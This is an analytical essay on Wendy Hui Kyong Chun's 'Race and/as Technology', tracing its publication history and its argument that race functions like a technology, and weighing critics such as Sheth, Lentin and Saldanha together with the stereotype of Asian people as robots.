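# Wendy Hui Kyong Chun's "Race and/as Technology": its argument, its critics and its link to machine learning

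## The essay and the dispute about race that it entered

In the essay *Introduction: Race and/as Technology; or, How to Do Things to Race* (2009), the media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun proposes that scholars study race as they might study a technology, by asking what it does and how. Most of the debate had asked what race is. Chun also argues that race has never been purely biological or purely cultural.

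Chun uses "technology" broadly, to include media and the practical arts as well as machines, and opens by asking whether race could be "a technique that one uses, even as one is used by it". According to Chun's curriculum vitae, Chun earned a degree in systems design engineering and English from the University of Waterloo in Canada (1992) and then a doctorate in English from Princeton (1999). By 2009 Chun had taught at Brown University for ten years, was an associate professor of modern culture and media there, and had published one book, *Control and Freedom* (2006), on power and paranoia in the age of fibre optics. In the author's note to the essay, Chun announced another, *Programmed Visions: Software, DNA, Race*, which came out in 2011 as *Programmed Visions: Software and Memory*.

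### The special issue and the later chapter

The essay introduced a special issue of *Camera Obscura*, a journal of feminism, culture and media studies from Duke University Press. Lynne Joyrich and Chun (2009) edited the issue, *Race and/as Technology*, which opens with Joyrich's preface and Chun's introduction, followed by five articles. Jennifer González writes about digital artists and the hope that people online could leave race behind. Eden Osucha traces the American right to privacy to white people's fear that the mass media would expose and sell them as Black people had been exposed and sold. Lisa Nakamura examines face recognition in the television series *24*, and Thomas Foster reads a Ted Chiang story about how people perceive faces. Beth Coleman makes a separate case for treating race as a technology.

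The art historian Megan Driscoll (2022), in *Introduction to No Template*, credits Coleman with stating the idea first and describes Chun's essay as an elaboration of it. Chun had certainly read Coleman's article, since the introduction summarises it. But Chun had given a lecture called "Race and Technology" in 2002 and published a chapter called "Race and/as Software" in 2007, so both the pairing of the two terms and the phrase "and/as" predate the special issue. How much of the later thesis was already there is unclear from the titles, so it seems safest to treat the two pieces as a pair, as Driscoll does. Driscoll adds that about ten years after they appeared, they were drawing much more attention from several disciplines, as books on race and computing multiplied.

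Chun revised the essay for Lisa Nakamura and Peter Chow-White's *Race After the Internet* (2012, pages 38 to 60), a collection of studies of race and digital media. Chun's curriculum vitae and Margaret Rhee's essay *In Search of My Robot* (2016) date the revised version to 2011, while Driscoll dates it to 2012, as does Daisy Pignetti's 2012 review of the collection. The dates probably differ because the book came out in late 2011 with a 2012 imprint. The bookseller Biblio lists the paperback under 5 October 2011, and publishers often print the coming year's date in books that they release in the autumn. The date to cite is 2012, as printed in the book.

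Chun ends the 2009 version with several pages on the articles in the special issue. The chapter version adds a passage on high-tech Orientalism, Chun's term for fiction that makes cyberspace exotic and navigable by reducing Asian and other non-white people to data or scenery. The editors of the online *Genealogy of the Posthuman* later republished the passage, with Chun's approval, as *High-Tech Orientalism (Cyberpunk & Race)* (2019). Before the chapter, Chun had lectured under that title in 1999 and developed the argument in *Control and Freedom*.

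Chun's question did change between the 2009 text and the chapter. In 2009 she asks in general terms whether thinking of race as a technology could turn race into a form of agency. In the chapter she asks whether anything insubordinate or creative could come from the position of Asian and Asian American people, whom writers and film-makers have often portrayed as robots or as data. The 2009 text does not discuss cyberpunk or robots, so a scholar who cites "Race and/as Technology" on the Asian American as machine, as Rhee does, is citing the chapter.

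### Race as biology and race as culture

When Chun wrote, a long-standing argument against racism was in difficulty. For a century and a half, many opponents of racism had tried to weaken the link between how a body looks and what people take its appearance to mean. Chun begins this history with Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist who had escaped from slavery. In an 1854 lecture, Douglass described a crowd of more than five thousand poor Irish people who, apart from their skin and hair, looked just like the enslaved workers on an American plantation, with the same gait and the same badly formed feet. If poverty and lack of schooling could produce such bodies in Ireland, descent could not explain them in America. Douglass also complained that racial theorists chose their pictures unfairly, setting the finest-looking Europeans beside the most oppressed Africans.

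The anthropologist Franz Boas made a different argument in 1931, against Sir Arthur Keith, who thought that nature had implanted racial antipathy. Boas granted that closed social groups may be hostile to one another by nature, but replied that nature does not determine who belongs to which group. Patricians and plebeians in Rome, Spartans and their helots, and rival religious denominations had all shown antipathies as strong as any between races. Chun infers from this that if people are hostile to whatever lies outside their group, then race matters as a means of making groups, and hostility will follow whatever boundaries people draw.

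After the Second World War, many scientists publicly renounced openly racist science in a series of statements from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The view that race was a cultural fact with no basis in biology then seemed to be accepted everywhere. It was a rare point of agreement between the sciences and the humanities, and humanists came to rely on it. Chun's example is the literary critic Henry Louis Gates Jr., who wrote in 1986 that race is "the ultimate trope of difference because it is so very arbitrary". (A trope is a figure of speech.) Gates contrasted race with sex, for which biological criteria do hold, and blamed careless language for making racial difference sound natural.

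Chun takes Gates to imply that more careful language could fix racism. On this view, racism comes from false pictures of people, and the remedy is to expose them and produce truer ones, which is much of what critics of film and television went on to do. This reading is a little unfair to Gates. In the passage Chun quotes, he observes that the groups divided by race often have "fundamentally opposed economic interests", which no reform of language would remove. Chun's account still describes a common strategy in the humanities, whether or not Gates held the view in its simplest form.

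### The return of race in genetics

The strategy's weak point was its dependence on science. A critic who says that race is an illusion because biologists have found no races lets biologists decide the question, and they may change their minds. By the 2000s some appeared to be doing so. Population geneticists were tracing ancient human migrations through small genetic differences, most of which have no visible effect on the body, and medical researchers were using race to assess a patient's risk of certain diseases.

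Chun surveys several responses, most in a sentence each. Jennifer Reardon, in a 2005 book on race and genomics, observed that the new findings had disturbed the post-war consensus. The findings caught many humanists off guard because their case rested on scientific evidence. Reardon also saw a deeper fault in the consensus, which required a clean division between "ideological" science, which had believed in races, and "true" science, which did not. Chun adds that scholars of media and culture had argued for years that nobody can make such a division. They were thus relying on a distinction about race that they rejected elsewhere.

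The philosopher of science Lisa Gannett denied that race had returned, arguing that it had never left the science of populations. Chun cites Gannett for the modern definition of a human race as a "breeding population" with certain gene frequencies, which gives the word a statistical meaning in place of the old one. The historian of science Evelynn Hammonds examined the biases behind how scientists and doctors use race, past and present. In the 2006 television series *African American Lives*, Gates used DNA tracing to fill out an African American history. This is consistent with Gates's claim twenty years earlier that race is arbitrary, since somebody may want to know where their ancestors lived without believing that humanity divides into races.

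Paul Gilroy, a theorist of race and culture, reached the most radical conclusion in *Against Race* (2000). He argued that racial thinking had always started from the skin, with people taking a visible mark on the body to reveal something hidden inside. Geneticists now examine the body at a scale far too small for the eye to see. If race exists at that scale, it is invisible and cannot serve as a sign of something hidden. Gilroy saw this as an opportunity to give up the idea of race altogether.

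Chun calls this debate important and offers to supplement it with an analysis of race's usefulness "regardless of its alleged essence". She could have disagreed more openly, because the essay contains material that counts directly against Gilroy. Chun quotes the anthropologist Ann Laura Stoler, who argued that the loose fit between visible marks and supposed inner qualities is one of the conditions that let racial thinking spread, since people can always revise what the marks mean. American law supports this. Under "one-drop" rules a person with any known African ancestor counted as Black, whatever they looked like, and segregation kept working even as race became harder to read from the body. Since race survived that change, the invisibility of genes gives little reason to expect its end.

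### Why the cultural account did not weaken racism

Chun thinks that answering the geneticists with a firmer defence of the post-war position, that race is cultural, would have achieved little even if the science had not changed. Her reason is that the idea of race as culture "has created no fewer social divisions" than the idea of race as biology.

The main support for this comes from the French philosopher Étienne Balibar, who gave the name neo-racism to racism that now appeals to fixed cultural differences instead of biology. A neo-racist can accept everything in the UNESCO statements and agree that nobody has inferior blood, but still argue that peoples have different ways of life, that these never change, and that everyone is better off if peoples stay apart. Culture then replaces blood as the justification for racism, and a critic who proves again that races have no biological basis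 refutes a claim the neo-racist never made.

Chun's example, which she takes from the literary scholar Anne Anlin Cheng, is the "doll test". The psychologists Kenneth and Mamie Clark showed Black children dolls that differed only in colour and asked which was nice and which looked bad. Many of the children preferred the white doll. Lawyers used such findings as evidence that segregation damaged Black children in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case in which the United States Supreme Court ruled in 1954 against segregation in public schools. Chun reports that some people later used the same evidence to argue for separate schools, saying that these would let Black children who thought badly of themselves form a "healthier" and more independent Black identity.

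The example doesn't fit Chun's use of it neatly. Chun writes in the main text that the test is "now" used in this way, but in an endnote attributes the argument to a group of white parents, whose phrase "white and Negro children" suggests a date before 2009. More importantly, the same parents also claimed that Black and white children differed in their patterns of learning ability. Cheng comments that white segregationists were turning an injury inflicted by society into an inherent disability. The parents therefore argued from both nature and culture, moving between them as it suited, whereas Balibar's neo-racists replace nature with culture. This makes the case a rather poor example of neo-racism but a good one of Chun's larger claim that race has never belonged wholly to either nature or culture.

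Chun may also overstate how much the cultural account failed. She writes that racism and racial images have proliferated since the war, and quotes the novelist Toni Morrison, who judged racism to be "as healthy today as it was during the Enlightenment". Morrison's judgment carries weight, but Chun offers no comparison of racism before and after 1945 that would support "no fewer". The doll test is partly evidence against this, since by Chun's own account it was pivotal in overturning school segregation. The evidence does support the more modest claim that calling race cultural gives no protection against racism, because racists can use that description too.

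Chun's last objection is to the choice between biology and culture itself. The strict separation of the two is fairly recent, and for most of the history of the word "race" nobody observed it. When the eighteenth-century naturalist Carl Linnaeus described the Asian variety of *Homo sapiens*, he listed yellowish skin, a melancholy temper and loose clothing together, without treating them as different kinds of fact. As late as the 1890s, according to the historian George Stocking, "blood" was thought to carry a people's customs and character as well as its looks. Chun dates the change to the acceptance of Mendelian genetics, which separated the germ cells that pass on traits from the rest of the body, so that nothing a person learned or suffered could be inherited. (This attribution is loose, since the biologist August Weismann had drawn that line before other scientists rediscovered Mendel's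 work in 1900.) Chun concedes that some earlier theorists, who gave the races separate origins, had already called racial differences biological, but holds that they did not strictly separate these from cultural ones.

If that history is right, the two sides were arguing over which of two categories race belongs in, when race had helped to create those categories. Chun describes race as "a means by which both are established and negotiated", and wants scholars to ask instead what relations race sets up between people.

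## The argument that race works as a technology

### What the simile claims

Chun uses "race as technology" as a simile. She claims a likeness close enough for one term to stand in for the other in an argument, "but not identity", so she does not have to hold that race is a technology in the way that the steam engine and the telephone are. *Race as Technology* (2017), a philosophical article that shares its title with Coleman's, comes closer to that position. It classes racial hierarchy as literally an industrial technology, in the same family as the car, and distinguishes this claim from Chun's analogy.

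Chun intends the simile to move scholars from the "what" of race to the "how", or from "knowing race to doing race". We can learn a good deal about the telephone by asking what people do with it, who gets to use it and how it changes their habits. Similarly, scholars can ask what a racial classification lets a railway company or a marriage registrar do, or what officials do when the classification stops working, without first deciding whether races exist in nature.

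Chun also makes a cleverer claim, that race "functions as the 'as'". Race, like a simile, sorts things into like and unlike. Little in the rest of the essay depends on this claim.

### Marks on the body and traits inside it

Chun starts by describing race as a mapping tool, which ties visible marks of the body to supposedly inborn traits that nobody can see, and draws boundaries between groups in the process. According to the historian Bruce Dain, whom Chun follows, "race" first meant people of common descent, such as a noble house. In the age of exploration it came to mean, roughly, the people of a region who supposedly looked alike, and naturalists did not apply it to humankind and its subspecies until the eighteenth century. Race became more useful to scientists in the nineteenth century, when they turned from visible structures to the hidden processes of life, because it linked the outside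 of the body to the inside.

Samira Kawash, a literary scholar, explains that the modern view treats skin colour as a sign of something deeper, so a person who sees racial difference sees both the skin and the inner difference it supposedly stands for. Only the skin is observable, however, and looking cannot confirm the inner difference inferred from it. Kawash writes that a gap can therefore open between what the body "says" and what it "means". Under American slavery, white people interpreted the body's meaning to suit themselves. Chun cites Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of slavery, who observes that what owners expected of enslaved people came to be mistaken for those people's nature.

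In Stoler's view, the gap does not weaken race, because racists can replace one supposed inner trait with another. Chun infers that race as biology and race as culture are both "mobile and flexible technologies", and that either can affect people whether or not it is true. The claim about effects is fairly secure, since laws against intermarriage bound people regardless of what geneticists later found. It does not settle whether either account is true.

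Chun then turns to technology, which always mixes science, art and culture. She cites the philosopher Bernard Stiegler for the view that humans and technology evolve together, and says "it therefore follows" that race has never been simply biological or cultural. That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison, because race could be like a technology in other ways without sharing its mixture of nature and culture. Chun's history of how Linnaeus and later writers mixed the two does support the conclusion. The simile describes that history well but adds no evidence.

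### Breeding and the railway carriage

Chun argues that accepting race as biology "also makes race technological", because it gives people something to work on. She applies this even to eugenics, whose supporters seem to have thought that race was purely biological. Charles Davenport, who led the American movement, wrote in his textbook *Heredity in Relation to Eugenics* (1911) that the laws by which farmers improve corn and racehorses also hold for humans, and he called the babies born each year "the world's most valuable crop". Chun takes the farming metaphor seriously, since a crop is natural but also cultivated. Davenport wanted young people to "fall in love intelligently" because he thought natural and sexual selection were not rational enough on their own. If biological selection has to be guided like this, calling race biological does not put it beyond human control. Davenport also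 defined biology very loosely, attributing vagrancy and any other characteristic that appeared in more than one generation to blood.

Segregation dealt with a different problem, which was how to sort people by race after abolition. Slavery had made "black" nearly synonymous with "slave" and "white" with "free", as Hartman notes, and abolition ended that difference in status. Railways made the sorting harder. The historian Grace Elizabeth Hale writes that white southerners in the first-class carriages of the late nineteenth century met Black passengers with good clothes and good manners, though many whites found it difficult to imagine Black people as anything other than poor. On the same trains, the rising white middle class saw how poor other whites were. People in a small town knew who everyone was, but on a train they had to judge strangers by appearance, and the signs of class no longer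 matched the signs of race.

Separate carriages solved this by moving the distinction from the passenger to the place. Once the law assigned Black and white passengers to different cars, observers no longer had to interpret anyone's clothes. Hale writes that segregation made race "dependent on space", and Chun describes it as a mapping that creates stark racial differences "where none necessarily exist". This is a slight overstatement, since the passengers did differ in colour. The law created a clear division that matched colour to standing, which the trains had lacked.

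Chun calls segregation a "racial technology", which makes race look like the product of a tool rather than a tool. She does not settle which it is, but race is probably both. A train conductor who orders a passenger into the other car is using a category that legislators have already made, and each such order helps keep the category in use.

### One descendant and two races

Chun's most telling example is in an endnote. Davenport believed that heredity worked through separate traits, such as eye colour and skin colour, which passed unchanged from one generation to the next. Suppose that a woman in the American South of 1911 has two very light-skinned parents, both officially "colored", and a white great-grandparent. Davenport held that such parents would probably have only light children, some of whom could pass for white away from home. In his view, the daughter's skin would be "as truly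 white" as her great-grandparent's, and her mental and moral qualities might be just as "typically Caucasian". He thought that a typical Caucasian could re-emerge from a mixture, though not often and only in the third or a later generation.

Under the one-drop rule, which looks only at ancestry, the same woman is Black.

It is hard to see how anyone could decide which standard is right about her race, but the purpose of each is much clearer. A breeder wants to know which traits a person will pass on, so it makes sense to consider the traits one by one. A legislature that wants to maintain a boundary needs a test that nobody can avoid by being pale, rich or well educated, and ancestry provides one. Showing these purposes is the clearest benefit of asking "how" instead of "what". The example is a little weak, though, because Davenport only called the Caucasian qualities "quite conceivable",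 and Chun does not show anyone using the theory to reclassify a living person. Davenport also wrote later about disharmonies in people of mixed descent in Jamaica, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an intact Caucasian could emerge from mixed ancestry.

Falguni Sheth (2009), in *Toward a Political Philosophy of Race*, compares two court cases that illustrate the point better. Homer Plessy, who looked white and had one Black great-grandparent, challenged Louisiana's separate railway cars and lost in the Supreme Court in 1896. In 1923 the court heard the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian who argued that he was Caucasian and could therefore become a citizen as a white person. The judges accepted that a "brown Hindu" and a "blond Scandinavian" might share a remote ancestor, but held that the average man knew perfectly well that they were different. Ancestry counted for more than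 appearance in Plessy's case and for less in Thind's, and both men lost. Sheth slightly overstates the Plessy ruling when she says the court upheld the one-drop rule, since it upheld the separate cars and left the states to define who was Black. The contrast between the cases is still strong evidence for Stoler's claim that the criteria are flexible.

### Enframing and standing reserve

Chun then adds a philosophy of technology from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought that people miss what matters about technology when they look only at tools. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger distinguished technology from its essence. He called the essence of modern technology "Ge-stell", translated as "enframing", and insisted that it was nothing like a machine. He described it as "the way in which the real reveals itself as standing-reserve", that is, as stock to store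 and use. Someone with this view of the world sees a river as a supply of water power and a forest as a supply of timber. Heidegger feared that people would become stock themselves while still imagining that they were lords of the earth.

Chun finds this in eugenics. Davenport's basic unit was the trait, and he saw a person as a carrier who held traits for a while and passed them on. Chun writes that racism of this kind "renders everyone into a standing reserve of genes", and she means "everyone" literally. Davenport was advising middle-class readers about their own marriages, and the philosopher Michel Foucault had argued that modern racists also aim to purify and regenerate their own race. The Nazis treated all human beings as stock to be destroyed or made more productive. Chun also sees a parallel with the slave trade. Hortense Spillers, a literary critic, wrote that captives on the Middle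 Passage were neither female nor male, because the traders counted them as quantities.

Heidegger's terms closely fit Davenport, one of Chun's two historical cases, since Davenport had already compared babies to a crop. They fit segregation, the other case, much more loosely and add little to it, because a separate carriage does not store or transmit anything and its purpose is to keep people apart.

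These ideas come from Heidegger, who joined the Nazi party in 1933. *Heidegger's Question* asks how anyone can trust the political understanding "of a one-time Nazi and anti-Semite". Hemming (2022), in *Heidegger's Race*, cites a passage in the philosopher's notebooks about the modern definition of humanity as a "Christian Hellenistic-Jewish" affair. Chun acknowledges Heidegger's involvement with Nazism and says it makes the resonance between his thought and analyses of racism "perhaps not surprising". She then quotes a 1949 lecture in which he called mechanised agriculture the same thing "in its essence" as the production of corpses in gas chambers.

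Chun uses the lecture to illustrate the resonance, but it is better evidence of a defect in the concept of enframing. If a motorised farm and a gas chamber are essentially the same, enframing cannot explain why the Nazis murdered some people and encouraged others to have children, and that selection was what they used race for. Chun supplies the missing distinction herself, rather than taking it from Heidegger, when she separates the people the Nazis meant to destroy from those they meant to optimise.

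This does limited damage to the essay, because Chun's account of eugenics rests on Davenport's own words and would stand without enframing. She would mainly lose the hope, which she shares with Heidegger, that poiesis offers a way out. She could also use Heidegger more modestly, for his warning against thinking of technology as neutral. *Techno-Racism* (Taylor, 2016), a dissertation that pairs enframing with whiteness, observes that people tend to regard both race and technology as morally neutral. A racial category seems harmless until somebody misuses it, just as a gun seems harmless on a firing range. Heidegger's warning applies equally to race, and one can accept it without accepting his politics.

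### Sheth's version

Sheth begins from that warning. She quotes it with "technology" changed to "race" throughout, so that it opens, "The essence of [race] is by no means anything [racial]." She seems to have reached the idea without Chun. The sociologist Alana Lentin, in *Race as a technology*, points out that Chun does not cite Sheth, but mistakenly places Sheth's book several years before Chun's essay because she dates the essay by its 2012 reprint. Both works appeared in 2009. Sheth did publish first, in an article. Her acknowledgements trace the relevant chapter to an issue of *Radical Philosophy Review*, which *Race as Technology* dates to 2004. Chun's notes do not mention the article, so Chun may well have reached the idea separately.

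In Sheth's account, race works in three ways. It is instrumental, because lawmakers use it to turn whatever they find threatening, which she calls the "unruly", into a set of classifications. It is naturalizing, because people forget that anyone made the classifications and think they rest on facts such as blood. And it conceals, because the result looks like the impartial rule of law and hides how exposed some groups are to state violence. Sheth's example is a blonde, blue-eyed woman with an enslaved ancestor, who in the nineteenth century might have been Black in Louisiana and white in South Carolina. The one-drop rule recorded known family history, often of rape or forbidden sex, but the talk of blood made that history look like biology.

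Sheth's terms fit Chun's example of the railway carriage well. A well-dressed Black passenger in first class was "unruly" merely by sitting there, and the law dealt with the threat by classifying the passenger. Lentin thinks Chun's account mainly concerns the naturalizing side of race. That is a fair description of the pages on Heidegger and stored traits, but the carriage example plainly shows race being used as an instrument.

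In Chun's account, people begin with a visible mark and infer something hidden from it, whereas in Sheth's, a group first comes to seem threatening and people then attach racial marks to it. Sheth can therefore say that the American government turned Muslims into a race after the attacks of September 2001. Chun's mapping tool fits this case less well because a religion is not a mark on the body. However, Sheth concentrates on courts and the state, and her scheme is less suited to the photographs, films and faces that interest Chun.

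### What the word adds and what it leaves out

Chun uses "technology" so broadly that the word may explain very little. In 1986, the sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant introduced the term "racial formation" for the process in which social, economic and political forces determine the content and importance of racial categories, while racial meanings shape those forces in turn. Chun quotes this definition and calls their work influential. The definition already describes how race works, so Chun needs to show what "technology" adds to it.

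*Race as Technology* defines a technology as a tool, open to deliberate and skilful use, that helps people produce, transform or control something. The article distinguishes a technology's grounds from its conditions. The grounds of a car include steel, engineers and assembly lines, and its conditions include roads and traffic laws. The grounds of racial hierarchy are whatever sorts people into races, and its conditions are whatever determines how being sorted affects them. A Black man who passes as white escapes the conditions, although the grounds stay the same. A man who is Black in New Orleans and white in Brazil has the same body in both places, but the grounds are different. The distinction between grounds and conditions separates these two cases, which Omi and Winant's definition does not.

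Chun cannot simply borrow the narrower definition, because it stresses deliberate use and she thinks that race also uses the people who use it. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin comes closer to her view in *Innovating Inequity* (2016), which describes race as a technology in need of "routine maintenance and upgrade". This description draws attention to the moments when a racial category fails and somebody repairs it, as southern legislators did with the trains. Omi and Winant could describe the same repairs in their own terms, so calling race a technology probably adds useful questions rather than a rival theory, which is less than Chun hopes for.

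A different worry is that nobody can study how race works without some idea of what it is. In *Reontologising race*, published three years before Chun's essay, the geographer Arun Saldanha (2006) complained that scholars who study only representations sidestep the question "What is race?" Historians can often avoid this problem by tracing how people in the historical record used the word, as the judges who ruled on Thind did. But Sheth also treats the Indian caste system as a parallel to the one-drop rule, though she says that caste depends on neither phenotype nor physical features. To draw that parallel she needs a criterion for race, and hers is that race turns a perceived threat into a division that looks natural. That criterion is an answer to Saldanha's question, as is Chun's description of race as a mapping tool.

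Chun would do better to accept this than to claim she has left the question behind. She defines race by what it does, as one might define a clock as a thing that tells the time. Such a definition need not bring back a biological account of race. Alcoff (1999), in *Towards a phenomenology of racial embodiment*, argues that race is real within social practices that people could change.

The philosopher Robin James, who taught Sheth's book, raised another doubt. When the question moves from what race is to how it works, James wrote in *Thoughts on philoSOPHIA 11 #2*, "we lose the body". The loss is hard to separate from something James admires in Sheth. In *Race as technology, or, on the racialization of non-human bodies*, James argues that if race is not a property of human bodies, people can racialise other things too, and that Americans do this to pit bulls when they treat the dogs as born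 criminals. Sheth does say that her subject is populations, not the body. James found a possible remedy in a lecture by the philosopher Alia Al-Saji, who also treated race as technology but centred the idea on the body. Al-Saji argued that people who contrast French with Muslim "culture" avoid mentioning bodies to hide the racial logic of what they are saying. A theory of race that also leaves out bodies would have trouble noticing this.

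Chun is less open to the objection than Sheth, because the mapping tool begins with visible marks. Yet in her account the body is a "signifier", something for others to read, and Saldanha objects to treating it as only that. He discusses a scene from Frantz Fanon's *Black Skin, White Masks* in which a white child on a train cries out at the sight of Fanon. Many theorists would say that the child's words produce Fanon as a Black subject. Saldanha replies that the dark skin was there before anyone spoke, and that the words brought out what it could do in a carriage full of paler people with a colonial history behind them. Chun's simile partly allows for this, since a tool needs something to work on, and *Race as Technology* counts human bodies among the raw materials of racial hierarchy. But calling bodies raw material suggests that they are inert, which Saldanha denies.

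## Whether race can be made to do different things

Chun concludes that, although people have used race for racist ends, the best way to fight racism may be "to make race do different things", not to deny that race exists. This political proposal goes well beyond the claim that scholars should study race by what it does, since a historian can study what the thumbscrew did without hoping to find a better use for it.

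Chun adds that nobody can make this change privately. Race helped to define what counts as private and public, so people who want to reformulate race would have to rethink those categories as well. She offers no programme for doing so. She relies mainly on four writers who do not agree with one another very well.

### From Heidegger to the cyborg

Heidegger feared that modern technology makes everything appear as stock, but he thought the ancient Greeks had known another way for things to appear, which they called poiesis. *The Question Concerning Technê*, a commentary on Heidegger's use of Aristotle, explains the idea through the making of a chalice. The craftsman brings together the other things responsible for the chalice, such as its material and form, and so helps it appear, rather than causing it in the modern sense. Heidegger hoped that people could confront technology through art,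 which he thought akin to technology but fundamentally different from it. Chun then asks how far thinking about race as technology could allow "race as poieses, or at least as a form of agency".

The two halves of that question don't belong together, because Heidegger did not think that people choose how the world reveals itself to them. In his account, both enframing and poiesis come to human beings "suddenly and inexplicably to all thinking". Nobody could bring about such a change by deciding to, and a plan to put race to better use would still treat race as a resource. Heidegger therefore gives Chun a contrast between two ways of seeing people, but no argument that race can move from one to the other.

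Chun finds a similar hope in Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique. In *Black Skin, White Masks*, a disabled veteran tells Fanon's brother to resign himself to his colour, as the veteran got used to his stump. Fanon refuses "to accept that amputation" and feels in himself a soul as deep as the deepest rivers. Chun notices that Fanon compares himself to something nonhuman, and asks whether his strength could come from accepting a likeness between people and technology, with race as a prosthesis.

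This reading is strained because a prosthesis replaces a missing limb, and Fanon's point is that he is missing nothing. The passage does support Chun in a simpler way, since Fanon keeps his colour and rejects only the veteran's view of it as an injury. But the chapter ends a few lines later with Fanon in tears, so he is not reporting success.

According to the literary theorist Homi Bhabha, colonial rulers wanted some of their subjects to imitate them but justified their rule by how they differed from those subjects. A good imitation made the difference harder to see, which is why Bhabha called mimicry "at once resemblance and menace". Chun infers that if people perform race repeatedly, as they perform gender, they can also parody it.

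Bhabha's mechanism is plausible, but the imitators don't necessarily gain anything from it. The well-dressed Black passengers in first-class carriages unsettled white southerners in this way, and southern legislators responded by requiring separate cars.

The last idea comes from Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science. In "A Cyborg Manifesto" she argued that modern machines had blurred the line between the natural and the artificial, and she welcomed the cyborg, a hybrid of human and machine, as a utopian figure. She admitted that cyborgs were the "illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism" and asked readers to see the domination and the possibilities together. Chun can take from this that a bad origin does not determine every later use. This is only a suggestion, though, and it fits awkwardly with the views of Heidegger, who saw danger in the closeness between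 humans and machines that Haraway embraced.

Chun's earlier claim that race is flexible gives her a better argument. If nothing in nature fixes what racial categories mean, people can change what the categories do. This makes better uses possible but doesn't make them likely, since Stoler had described the same flexibility as a reason that racism survives. Chun seems aware of this gap, because she phrases most of the steps after Heidegger as questions and says only that changing the uses of race "might" be the best way to fight racism.

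### The stereotype of the Asian robot

In the chapter version, Chun applies the proposal to a difficult case, the demeaning stereotype of Asian people as robots or data, which already links race to technology.

Her main example of high-tech Orientalism is William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984). Gibson wrote it when the United States seemed to be losing its place as the leading financial power, and he imagined a future dominated by Japanese and other foreign corporations. The heroes are still American "console cowboys", who connect themselves to cyberspace, a visual display of the world's data, and steal from it. Gibson makes cyberspace exotic by repeatedly comparing it to Ninsei, a street in a Japanese city. In Chun's reading, the local people become landmarks by which the cowboy steers, fixed in the past while he moves freely. Readers share his pleasure in finding his way when they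 work out the confusing plot. Chun calls high-tech Orientalism a paranoid reaction to global flows of money and data. She distinguishes it from colonialism because the cowboys do not rule this world, and the thrill of navigating it makes up for their lack of control.

Chun then borrows the concept of abjection from Karen Shimakawa, who writes about Asian American performance and takes it from the philosopher Julia Kristeva. People form a sense of themselves by casting out whatever they find loathsome, and abjection means both this process and the condition of whatever they cast out. On this account, the cowboy appears fully human because the novel portrays Asian people as machine-like. Chun adds that writers portray African Americans in the opposite way, as primitive and "too human".

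If Chun is right, it is not enough to answer the stereotype of Asian people as robots by insisting that they are human too, because that leaves in place a standard of humanity that depended on excluding them. But accepting the label may simply confirm it. Chun asks whether Asian Americans could take on the role of robot critically, in a way that would let everybody "embrace their inner robot". Including everybody matters because the label cannot set Asian people apart if it applies to all of us.

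Chun looks for an answer in *Robot Stories*, a 2003 film by Greg Pak, which opens with a stream of ones and zeros that turns out to come from little robots. One robot malfunctions, changes colour and produces a 2, and soon the others are changing colour and producing all the ordinary digits. Chun concludes that the robots are colourful and count as humans do. By the end of the film, she argues, whiteness has lost its usual invisibility, and Asian Americans and African Americans have not simply taken its place. Keeling (2014), in *Queer OS*, reports that Chun credits Coleman's article with leading her to reconsider her earlier view of high-tech Orientalism. Keeling, who wants to bring queer theory into the study of new media, stresses the robot's malfunction. She thinks a fault in whatever keeps "robot" and "human" apart might let people rearrange the two.

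The film shows that an artist can rework the stereotype. We would need evidence about audiences to show that the reworking changes how anyone treats Asian people.

Margaret Rhee builds on Chun's account in *In Search of My Robot*, but thinks Chun makes the connection sound like only a resemblance. Rhee argues that Americans formed their ideas of the robot and of the Asian American together, largely through ideas about labour and immigration. One of her examples is a 2014 report on robots in *The Economist*, "Immigrants from the Future". Other scholars have also studied the stereotype in the workplace. Bui (2022) traces its history in *Model Machines*, and *Asian Roboticism* (2020) considers whether the automation of work will complicate it or make it worse.

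Rhee calls the artist's response "racial recalibration", by which she means tinkering with new technologies to change what people think they know about Asians as robots. She developed the idea in a study of Nam June Paik's robots of the 1960s and extends it to the cover of one of Haraway's books. Haraway had written of the "nimble fingers" of Asian women and imagined the women who made computer chips as cyborgs who might guide political opposition. The painter Lynn Randolph was struck by this description and asked a Chinese student named Grace Li to pose. *In Search of My Robot* explains that the painting shows Li at a giant keyboard under a galaxy. She has a computer board on her chest and a tiger headdress, and Randolph wrote that she "can do anything".

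Randolph changes the meaning of the figure from an obedient pair of hands to someone in command, but the women in the chip factories gain little from this. Rhee herself notes that critics objected when Haraway grouped these women with feminist protesters in California, and that Haraway later revised her position.

Lisa Nakamura's work on the same industry shows how a flattering image can also limit the work people are given. The first chapter of *The Inattention Economy* (Nakamura, 2026), a book about the women of colour who built the internet, draws on her earlier essay "Indigenous Circuits". The essay is about Navajo women who assembled circuits for Fairchild Semiconductor in New Mexico. Fairchild's publicity likened the circuits to Navajo rugs, as though the women's heritage had prepared them for the work. This use of race was different from open insult, but it still matched a group of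 people to low-paid work.

### Coleman's trapdoor and Lentin's objection

Coleman's version of the proposal is bolder than Chun's. Race has usually been a "trap", but Coleman thinks it could also be a "trapdoor", a way out. She compares race to a hammer and asks whose hands it is in. She also compares it to an algorithm inherited from the Enlightenment, which people could reprogram from "inheritance" to "insurrection".

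One of Coleman's main examples is Barack Obama's speech on race in Philadelphia in March 2008, while he was running for president. In her view, Obama used race as a tool for changing society. She thinks his listeners still saw a Black man, but with much less prejudgment about what that meant.

Lentin finds this naive. She defines race as a technology for managing human difference whose main goal is to produce and maintain white supremacy, and she doubts that being adaptable means it can serve any purpose. She points out that people have already used race beyond biology, fixing one another in place by culture, religion and geography instead. Race "has always constrained, never freed". Lentin also argues that Obama enforced racial rule as president, citing American policy in Somalia.

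The point about Somalia shows that a Black president can serve an order that harms Black people elsewhere, but it does little to rebut Coleman's claim, which was about how Americans perceived him. Coleman's claim also has a weakness, because a close reading of a speech cannot show how much its listeners prejudged him.

Lentin's more general claim is harder to assess because she partly contradicts it. She concedes that people can sometimes use race to resist power and that those who share a racial identity can build solidarity on it. Later in the same essay, she writes that there are no historical or contemporary examples of race being used for anything but "nefarious purposes". She could reconcile the two by saying that resistance uses the groups that race has created and not race itself, but this would make her claim true by definition. If race means whatever upholds white supremacy, nothing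 that weakens white supremacy could count as a use of race.

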